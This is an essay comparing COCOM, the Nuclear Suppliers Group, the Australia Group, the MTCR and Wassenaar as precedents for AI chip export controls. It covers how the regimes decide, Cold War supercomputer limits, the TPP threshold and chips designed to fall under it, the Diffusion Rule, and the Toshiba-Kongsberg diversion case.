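# COCOM, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Wassenaar, the MTCR and the Australia Group as models for AI chip controls

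## How the five regimes are built and how they decide

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since 1949, the countries that make sensitive technology have formed groups, called supplier regimes, to align these laws. A regime is usually not based on a treaty. Its members agree on a control list of items whose export needs a licence, and each government then puts the list into its own law.

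Five regimes come up often in debates about AI chip controls. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) withheld Western technology from the Soviet Union, its allies and China during the Cold War. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) try to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed COCOM, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Some officials and researchers want to model chip controls on one of these regimes, while others cite them as warnings.

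All five regimes started from the same problem. If one country withholds a machine and a firm elsewhere sells an equivalent, the buyer still gets the machine and the first country's exporter loses a sale. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a study for the US Congressional Research Service, gives two separate reasons to coordinate. Controls work better, and exporters in the country that imposes them lose fewer sales. A control by one supplier can still be useful, because removing one seller from the market can raise the price, and a government that mainly wants to signal disapproval may not care who else sells. Over time, though, buyers who stop trusting a supplier may build their own industry. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that export controls had helped to create foreign competitors for American space companies, though other analysts dispute this.

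This difficulty is acute for the chip controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, including those used to train AI systems, and of the machines that manufacture chips. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures many of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms supply other essential equipment. The United States therefore needed foreign governments to cooperate almost at once. Casey notes reports that Japan and the Netherlands agreed to similar restrictions within a few months. The Dutch government acted under American pressure, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies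 to bypass Russian blockade*.

### Three forms of coordination

Casey identifies three ways in which governments have coordinated export controls. A closed group admits a small number of states with common interests and may aim its controls at particular countries, as COCOM did. A conditionally open group publishes its principles and lets any state apply, but to join, a state must accept the group's commitments and the existing members must agree to admit it. The four surviving regimes all have this form. In an ad hoc deal, a few governments agree on controls for one limited purpose without creating an institution. The understanding among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking equipment is an example. Policymakers often use the term "plurilateral controls" for coordination among a few like-minded countries, whether or not they set up a standing group.

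None of these forms has been legally binding. The regimes differ in whom they target, who may join, and what a single member can block. The table's membership figures for the NSG and the MTCR are for the end of 2023 and come from Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*.

| Regime | Founded | Target | Members | Decision rule | Who licenses each sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
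| COCOM | 1949–50; ended 1994 | Soviet Union, its allies and China | 17 at most | Unanimity, on the lists and on each exception request | The exporter's government, after every other member agrees to an exception |
| NSG | 1974–75 | Spread of nuclear weapons; no named country | 48 | Consensus on guidelines and lists | Each member, under shared conditions |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Spread of chemical and biological weapons; no named country | 42 countries and the EU | Consensus on guidelines and lists | Each member |
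| MTCR | 1987 | Spread of missiles and drones for such weapons; no named country | 35 | Consensus on guidelines and lists | Each member, with a strong presumption of denial for the most sensitive systems |
| Wassenaar | 1996 | Destabilising build-ups of arms and dual-use goods; no named country | 42 | Consensus on guidelines and lists | Each member |

### COCOM and the veto over single sales

COCOM grew out of private talks among the United States, Britain and France. By 1949, with news of the Soviet atomic bomb, the British and French were worried enough about trade with the Soviet bloc to negotiate a common control list with their neighbours, and American officials were glad to let them lead. The participants settled the framework in November 1949 and started work on 1 January 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress,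 says the agreement was probably never written down. It was most likely a gentlemen's agreement in which each government promised to follow licensing rules that all of them had approved. COCOM had seven members at the start and fifteen by the end of 1953, including West Germany and Japan.

Secrecy was part of COCOM's design. The US government disclosed its existence only in 1953, and the committee never published its lists, although outsiders could work out most of their contents from lists some members published at home. Open parliamentary debate about the embargo might have forced several European governments to leave. West German officials were still making this argument to American researchers thirty years later.

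American aid did much to hold COCOM together in its first years. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost 6.3 billion dollars, while the region's imports from and exports to Eastern Europe totalled about 1.8 billion. A US law of 1951, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to any country that shipped restricted goods to the communist states, though no president ever carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and US leverage was fading. But COCOM lasted almost forty more years, so aid cannot be the whole explanation. Casey stresses that each government could see what its neighbours were refusing to sell, and so had less reason to fear that they would secretly take the business. The list also gave Japan an excuse to refuse awkward requests from Moscow or Beijing.

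COCOM reviewed exceptions to its embargo one sale at a time. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a target country applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it sent an exception request to Paris, where delegates from all the members met every week. Each government considered the item's specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. A single objection blocked the request. Decisions were due within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension and then weekly extensions if the requesting country was willing to wait. The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member because five of its departments first had to agree on an American position.

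COCOM members had no legal obligation to accept a refusal. A government could declare a "national interest exception" and sell anyway, but a State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. Governments also kept some of the most sensitive cases away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it dealt with the other members directly at a high political level.

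Over time the exceptions became a substantial trade. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* puts approved sales at $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, unadjusted for inflation. Members approved some 7,200 requests between 1971 and 1978, and just under half of those came from the United States, although it had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo. The United States probably made so many requests because computers accounted for most of the value of approved exceptions in the mid-1970s, and American firms were often the preferred or only supplier. American firms have a comparable position in AI chips now. Advocates of a new COCOM do not always give much attention to the fact that a chip regime with COCOM's rule would therefore give foreign governments a say over many American sales.

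COCOM members rarely refused requests outright. They turned down 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. These counts probably understate the veto's effect, because they leave out sales that governments gave up on and sales that firms never proposed. In 1976 governments withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that the committee approved that year. A few large contracts may account for much of the withdrawn total, and governments can also withdraw requests for commercial reasons.

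Other members suspected that Washington was holding up their exports to help its own companies. The US National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) reports that a panel looked into this on visits to Europe and Asia and found no evidence of it. The panel was more worried about the unanimity rule. It accepted that every member should have to agree before an item was added to the control list. But removing an item also required unanimity, so one country could keep a control in force after the rest had stopped believing in it. Those countries would then support the control in name but enforce it laxly. The panel suggested letting less than the full membership remove an item, and adding a "sunset" rule under which some entries would lapse unless members justified them again.

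The exception process also let members change policy quickly without rewriting the control lists, so they could treat the Soviet Union and China differently under the same lists. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to allow no more exceptions for the Soviet Union on items under the general embargo. In 1985 members agreed to process requests for sales to China faster, because the United States by then regarded China as a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union.

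### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its exception for India

COCOM's members wanted to hold back a rival bloc, whereas the NSG began because a country outside that contest had used nuclear imports meant for peaceful purposes to make a bomb. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. It was the first test by a state that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, then began to meet in London. A closed Western group could not have controlled these exports, because the Soviet Union also exported nuclear technology. Soviet interests on this subject were close enough to Washington's for the two to cooperate.

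The London group wrote guidelines with a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that the buyer does not use the material for weapons. The group was largely inactive between 1978 and 1991. It became active again after a 1990 conference of the treaty's parties recommended tighter supply rules, and Brockmann and Héau describe two large changes its members made in 1992. The members adopted guidelines for dual-use goods with nuclear applications and a system for telling one another about refused licences. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of trigger-list exports, so a buyer outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. Previously, inspection of the imported item could be enough.

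India did not meet that condition. It had never joined the NPT, kept part of its nuclear programme for weapons, and tested again in 1998. In September 2008 the group waived the rule for India alone, at the request of the United States, which had negotiated a civil nuclear agreement with New Delhi. The Bush administration argued that India was not going to disarm whatever the suppliers did, that it had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology, and that the deal would put more Indian reactors under inspection and commit India to the group's export rules. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal. India also promised to continue its moratorium on tests.

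Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms, and many arms control specialists opposed the waiver itself. They said that India would get the main commercial benefit of the treaty without its obligations, and that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. They also feared the precedent, because Pakistan, and China on its behalf, could ask why India deserved an exception and Pakistan did not. The argument about uranium is hard to answer, because the waiver did not require India to stop making material for bombs. The administration had a stronger case against continued refusal, since three decades of it had not brought India into the treaty.

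Every member could have used the consensus rule to protect the 1992 condition, but under heavy American lobbying none held out to the end. Consensus has been much more of an obstacle to India's membership of the NSG. India joined the MTCR in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, but the NSG has admitted no new members since 2013, and India was still lobbying for a place in 2023 with public American support.

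### The Australia Group and the MTCR

The other two non-proliferation groups are built similarly. In 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had made the chemical weapons it used against Iran with ingredients and equipment from several Western countries. Australia called the suppliers together the next year. The Australia Group has since added biological weapons, and Australia still provides the chair and an informal secretariat. At the group's latest plenary, in June 2026, 42 countries and the European Union took part, and the chair repeated that every participant keeps sovereign control over its own licensing (Australia Group, 2026). Russia is not a member, though it belongs to the other three regimes that still operate.

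The G7 countries founded the MTCR in 1987 to restrict missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and later widened it to cover chemical and biological payloads. Members accept a strong presumption against exporting the most capable systems, but cannot veto each other's sales. A country can also declare that it follows the rules without joining. These "adherents" get technical briefings and some access to the group's work but no vote. Only four countries had made this declaration by the end of 2023. Many more base their own laws on the regimes' lists without any formal declaration.

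### Wassenaar and the veto over the list

COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Many of the allies now wanted to bring Russia and the other new states into the world economy, and an embargo committee hindered that. In 1993 the members agreed to dissolve COCOM, and it stopped work on 31 March 1994. Many states still wanted to coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, but talks on a replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lasted until 1996. COCOM's former targets took part in the talks, and Russia became one of the arrangement's 33 founding states, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026).

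With this membership, Wassenaar could hardly work like COCOM. Its founding text states that it is not aimed at any state or group of states and will not impede genuine civilian trade. In practice, the United States insisted that all participants maintain policies against arming Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but these targets did not divide the members. Each member alone decides whether to approve an export. Wassenaar has no formal equivalent of COCOM's no-undercut rule, which barred a member from selling what another had refused to sell to the same destination. Members are supposed to inform and consult one another, but they may then go ahead with the sale. A senior State Department official told the Senate in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM", and within a few years of its founding critics in Congress were complaining that it lacked COCOM's powers.

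No member can stop another's sale, but any member can block a change to the control list, because changes require consensus. This mattered less while the members broadly agreed on what was dangerous. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the rule repeatedly. It reportedly blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies, according to Brockmann and Héau, and it has delayed the choice of chairs and the issue of plenary statements in the regimes it belongs to. When the Netherlands was preparing to propose its new controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, the responsible Dutch minister said Russia might well block them.

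*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares security agreements for lessons about AI, classifies Russia's alleged freezing of part of the Wassenaar control list as non-compliance. That seems wrong, because Wassenaar requires every member's agreement and any member may withhold it, so Russia did not have to break the procedures to freeze part of the list. Better verification or tougher penalties would not prevent this.

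The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions at a modest level. Its most recent plenary statement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), reports that the 42 members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed controls on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. It mentions no new control on chips or chipmaking equipment. South Korea took over the chair for 2026, and the members scheduled their next plenary, the thirtieth-anniversary meeting, for December 2026.

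Russia is only one reason for the slow pace. 42 governments need a long time to agree on technical wording, even when nobody is obstructing it. American interest has also fallen. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, write in a 2026 analysis that the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

### Deals outside the regimes

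Governments that cannot get an item onto the Wassenaar list have begun to control it anyway. The EU's common control list followed what the regimes had agreed, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar could hold up European law. In May 2024 the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, welcomed a plan to write the blocked controls into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The list that the EU published in November 2025 included items that EU states supported but on which the regimes had failed to reach unanimity, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes a September 2026 update that added some advanced computing chips and equipment for making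 and inspecting the masks used in the most advanced lithography. That update combined formal regime decisions with other commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that a growing number of other states are also controlling items without regime agreement.

Ad hoc deals predate this dispute. While COCOM was in force, the United States made separate arrangements with Japan in 1984, and later with Canada, to limit supercomputer exports beyond what COCOM required. This is perhaps the closest Cold War precedent for the chip controls, because it involved a very powerful kind of computer, a small number of producers, and a deal outside the main regime. In 2022 the United States and 37 other countries agreed to impose similar controls on Russia and Belarus, again without founding an institution.

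Smaller groups can act quickly, and no outsider has a veto. But someone still has to identify which machines or chips matter and describe them precisely enough for a customs officer. Bromley and Maletta at SIPRI point out that Wassenaar members had discussed controls on semiconductors and quantum computers there before governments adopted them on their own. If officials stop attending Wassenaar meetings, the smaller groups will have to do that technical work themselves.

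## Deciding which goods and destinations to control

Suppliers that agree to coordinate must specify what they will withhold and from whom. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, notes that any control system assumes governments can define the items that worry them and identify the buyers who should not have them. Both assumptions can fail within a few years when dual-use technology changes quickly.

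A government can control a finished product, the materials that go into it, or the equipment used to make it. It usually also needs a technical limit, so that it doesn't have to license every computer, and it has to choose which countries the limit applies to.

### COCOM's lists and the "small yard"

COCOM kept one list for munitions and another for nuclear items, and its members rarely argued about either. Most of their work concerned the industrial list of dual-use goods, which *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes as having three parts. Members embargoed List I items unless everyone agreed to an exception. They could sell List II items up to a fixed value or number of units. They could sell List III items freely, but the exporting country had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale to the committee.

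The researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre used published national lists and interviews to estimate the length of COCOM's secret embargo list. They counted 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. The total fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958. The list had grown back to about 150 items by the mid-1960s and stayed near that length, with 149 in March 1976.

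Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the controls on China as a "high fence" around a "small yard" of critical technologies. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that small yards grow, and give three reasons from the Cold War. Civilian industry supports military power, so officials keep finding more goods that matter. Governments also add controls to punish a rival for an invasion or for repression at home. And politicians attack any official who lets something through, so officials prefer to control too much.

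COCOM's list more than tripled in its first two years or so, during a war, which fits the argument. It then lost well over half its items in six years, because the war had ended and the European members wanted more trade. By the mid-1960s it had grown again by over a quarter, and its length then hardly changed for a decade. The second rise gives the argument some support, but the list could also shrink, and its largest expansion came in a crisis. The count is a crude measure, because one entry can cover a single machine or a whole industry, and most of the later revisions rewrote technical descriptions without adding or removing items. Most of Lind and Mastanduno's examples come from the late 1970s and 1980s, after the count ends, and several concern what the United States wanted its partners to accept.

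The chip controls have grown faster than COCOM's list did after 1952. In October 2023 the United States tightened its chip limits and extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But in April 2025 the Trump administration restricted another Nvidia chip, then permitted it again by August, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. BIS can expand the American list or trade parts of it away much more quickly than COCOM could change its own, because BIS writes the list alone, while COCOM's European members could press for a shorter list and veto additions.

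### Controlling the ingredients and the equipment

The Australia Group controls precursors, the chemicals from which someone could make a weapon, because nobody openly exports nerve gas and a list of finished chemical weapons would stop very little trade. Many precursors also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make mustard gas and some inks and dyes. When an exporter applies for a licence, officials can ask whether the buyer really makes ink and whether the quantity is plausible. The group also controls equipment, using technical limits to separate the more worrying models from the rest. Its list includes reaction vessels lined with corrosion-resistant materials, and fermenters above a certain size that can grow microbes without releasing them into the air. The Nuclear Suppliers Group uses the same approach for its dual-use list.

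*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating AI chips as another such input and guarding them as governments guard enriched uranium. It argues that chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, and that computing power correlates at over 95 per cent with AI models' scores on standard tests. Precursors seem to me a better comparison than uranium, if only because chips have an enormous civilian market.

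A bomb needs a minimum mass of uranium, but nobody has identified an amount of computing power below which an AI system is harmless.

Controls on lithography machines apply one step earlier in the supply chain, to the equipment that makes the chips. Without them, a ban on chip sales would mainly encourage the buyer to make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the aim as controlling "key gateway items" that China needs and does not make. COCOM's 1978 criteria were similar. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), they covered goods in which the target countries were so deficient that they could not close the gap in a reasonable time during a war.

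Lithography machines are easier to control than chemical precursors in one respect, because many firms make precursors and only ASML makes the most advanced machines. But a factory uses up its chemicals and has to order more, while a lithography machine prints chips for years, so China can still use the machines it bought before the controls. Suppliers keep some influence over those machines through maintenance, and Lind and Mastanduno report that the second Trump administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict servicing at Chinese plants. The lithography controls are also meant to keep a whole country's industry behind, whereas Australia Group members expect to approve most precursor sales once they have checked the buyer.

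### The supercomputer limits

Supercomputer controls are the closest precedent for a limit on computing power. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) traces the American limit from 1992, when the Commerce Department required a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS in its supercomputer agreement with Japan, but Japan protested and would agree only to 1,500.

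In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system, effective January 1996, that sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and a few others needed no licences. The second tier, which included South America and much of South-East Asia, needed them for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. The third tier of 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, had one limit for civilian buyers and a lower one for military buyers. Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and a few others could buy almost nothing.

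| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | All exports of supercomputers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | All exports of supercomputers |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (military buyers: 2,000) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (military buyers: 6,500) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
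| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

The limit rose because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In August 2000 officials expected machines with eight standard processors to reach 26,000 MTOPS early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit reportedly matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

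Even these increases did not keep pace with what buyers could assemble themselves, and licensing individual machines could do little to stop a buyer from linking many smaller ones. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that people had already linked readily available components into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that the expertise to build clusters was available worldwide, although running one was harder than building it.

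MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor and memory. In 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts found that the actual performance of delivered systems could differ from their calculated performance by a factor of two.

A workable limit has to be above the performance that is widely available and below the performance that the uses of concern require. No such limit existed for many military uses. A Defense and Commerce study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a computer rated at 958 MTOPS. As early as 1991, a National Academies appendix called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study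 that the government commissioned before it created the tiers, concluded that the government could not effectively control some computer exports.

In December 2005 Wassenaar's members replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. Scientific simulations need that precision but AI mostly does not, so the United States needed another measure when it decided to control AI chips.

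### Measuring an AI chip

That measure is total processing performance (TPP). The official formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets already include the doubling, so in practice exporters multiply the advertised speed by the length of the numbers in bits. If a chip works at several lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters must ignore the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

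Nvidia advertises 312 teraflops, or trillions of operations per second, for its A100 chip at 16 bits. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the October 2023 threshold of 4,800. For the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists 148 teraflops at 16 bits and 296 at 8 bits. Either figure gives a TPP of 2,368.

The H20 also had to stay below two lower limits. The 2023 rule covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more if the density is at least 3.2. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* gives the H20 a density of 2.9. Its TPP was 32 points below the first limit, and its density was slightly below the second.

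Nvidia had done something similar before. The original rule of October 2022 applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut that speed and sold the slower chips in China as the A800 and H800. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, BIS then dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density. The density test makes it harder to escape the rule by dividing one powerful design into several small chips.

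TPP leaves out memory, even though memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text with a language model. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates the text.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 4,992 | about 2.0 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 |

The H20 has less than half the A100's TPP but twice its memory bandwidth. It has 15 per cent of the newer H200's TPP and 83 per cent of its memory bandwidth, using NVIDIA's specifications for the H200's memory. The threshold limited the H20's usefulness for training models much more than its usefulness for running them.

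Clusters remain a problem too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the chip controls rest on the assumption that buyers cannot combine weaker chips or rent computing power, but do not prevent either. On TPP alone, about seven H20s equal one H200. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would instead regulate any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That addresses the failure of 2000 directly, but customs officers cannot tell from a shipment whether its chips will be used in such a cluster, so the rule would require inspections of data centres.

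The chip rule still has advantages over the MTOPS limits of the 1990s, when the government tried to control finished computers while their processors were on sale everywhere. The chip rule controls the processor itself, few companies make good ones, and BIS can lower the limit if buyers start to combine weaker chips.

A government can also leave the limit where it is while technology improves. Sullivan had rejected the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and wanted as large a lead as possible. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resulting gap. By 2025 the best Nvidia chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one Nvidia could export under the rules. After Washington agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy the H200, the gap fell to 3.54 times. These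 ratios assume that the controls work and that no one else sells comparable chips.

In January 2026 BIS formalised the change for China and began to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule now covers memory bandwidth as well as processing performance, and the H200 is below both limits. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) lists further conditions, including third-party testing, a ban on military use and a 50 per cent cap on sales. Supporters of such sales argue that a complete cutoff would push China to replace American chips sooner. But Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that Huawei's production was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. If these estimates are right, China doesn't have enough chips, and large H200 sales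 would ease the shortage even though Huawei's best chip is nearly as powerful.

### Country tiers and quotas

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration revived country tiers with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that it was also the first American rule to control the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most other countries received a quota of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and companies that met security conditions could get separate allowances.

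The tiers of the 1990s limited the power of each computer but not the number, so a buyer in China could order any number of computers below the limit and connect them. The Diffusion Rule's quotas addressed clusters of controlled chips by limiting the total, much as COCOM's List II had done for other goods. They also required the government to keep an accurate count of chips across well over a hundred countries.

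Sorting countries into tiers caused offence that sorting chips did not. According to the Arms Control Association, the Clinton administration moved Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic into the top tier for computer exports in 1999, just after they joined NATO. The Diffusion Rule put all three in the middle tier, below France and Germany. In May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

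BIS then drafted a replacement that sorted buyers mainly by the size of their orders. According to Fudan University's account, which is based on press reports from March 2026, purchases of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through a light procedure, and larger ones would have needed prior government approval. A company that wanted more than 200,000 would have needed security assurances from its government and matching investment in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought the draft could limit the spread of the technology but objected that it applied everywhere and looked like a way to bargain with allies. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views. On 13 March the government's website showed that it had been withdrawn.

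### When the rule no longer fits the technology

The MTCR's strictest controls apply to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. The limit suited ballistic and cruise missiles, but it also covered large reusable drones such as the American Reaper and Global Hawk. The regime did not cover fighter jets, which could carry far more. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down.

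The United States proposed looser treatment for slower drones, but MTCR members did not reach consensus. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would unilaterally place drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour in the less sensitive category. In 2025 it went further and began to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft. The change makes sense for these drones, but arms control specialists worried more about the method, since any other member could now reinterpret an inconvenient limit in the same way.

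Wassenaar's members had the opposite problem with their entry on "intrusion software", which covered people they did not want to control. They added it in December 2013, after companies had sold hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents. It covered the know-how for developing software designed to evade a computer's defences and take data or run outside commands, as well as the systems that create or deliver such software. Security researchers objected that it also covered much of their own work. Researchers often write code that exploits a flaw to show that the flaw is real, then send it to the software's maker in another country, and a licence requirement could have delayed the repair.

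When BIS proposed to put the entry into American law in 2015, it drew so much criticism that it shelved the proposal and went back to Wassenaar. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on know-how, and both exemptions appear in BIS's 2023 rule. The amendment took four years because every member had to agree to it, while BIS needed only one year to close the gap that Nvidia found in its chip rule.

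## Stopping smuggling, theft and resale

A licensing system depends on exporters telling officials the truth about what they are selling and who will use it. In COCOM's best-known scandal, companies in Japan and Norway lied about both, and their governments did not find out for years. Officials call it diversion when a controlled item reaches a forbidden user or use. Diverted goods often travel through a third country, but the goods in this case went straight to Leningrad.

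### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB sought machines that could cut large ship propellers. It used a small Japanese trading company to approach Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics company Toshiba held a small majority. The 1981 deal covered four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could control nine axes of movement at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that ran them. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the same customer four smaller, five-axis machines for $10.7 million.

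COCOM's rules barred selling the Soviet Union machine tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the large machines were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity project, and it later described the smaller ones as drilling machines. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers would run less advanced equipment. Both governments approved the exports based on these descriptions. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Kongsberg employees then restored the large machines to full capability at the Leningrad factory.

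Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had committed other violations too, illegally exporting more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, most of them less powerful three-axis models. Some Toshiba employees told investigators that they thought companies in other countries were also breaking the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that the company claimed the Soviets already had French equipment for making submarine propellers. The Norwegian police also reported earlier French sales.

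Accounts of the discovery differ. *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates it to 1987, when American intelligence analysts found advanced propellers on Soviet submarines. But an employee of the Japanese trading company had written to COCOM about the sale in December 1985, allegedly after trying to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine. Another account credits the US Defense Department, which noticed the quieter submarines and combined this with other evidence. About a year after the letter, the Americans pressed Japan and Norway to investigate, and the affair became public in the spring of 1987. No licensing officer or COCOM delegate caught the false paperwork in any of these accounts.

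Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and executives resigned at both the company and its parent. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. In 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale of the machines. The three-year time limit for prosecuting that sale had already passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Japan and Norway both strengthened their export laws, partly to satisfy an angry US Congress.

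Many Americans believed the machines had done enormous damage. Some said the machines had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody really knew what it was.

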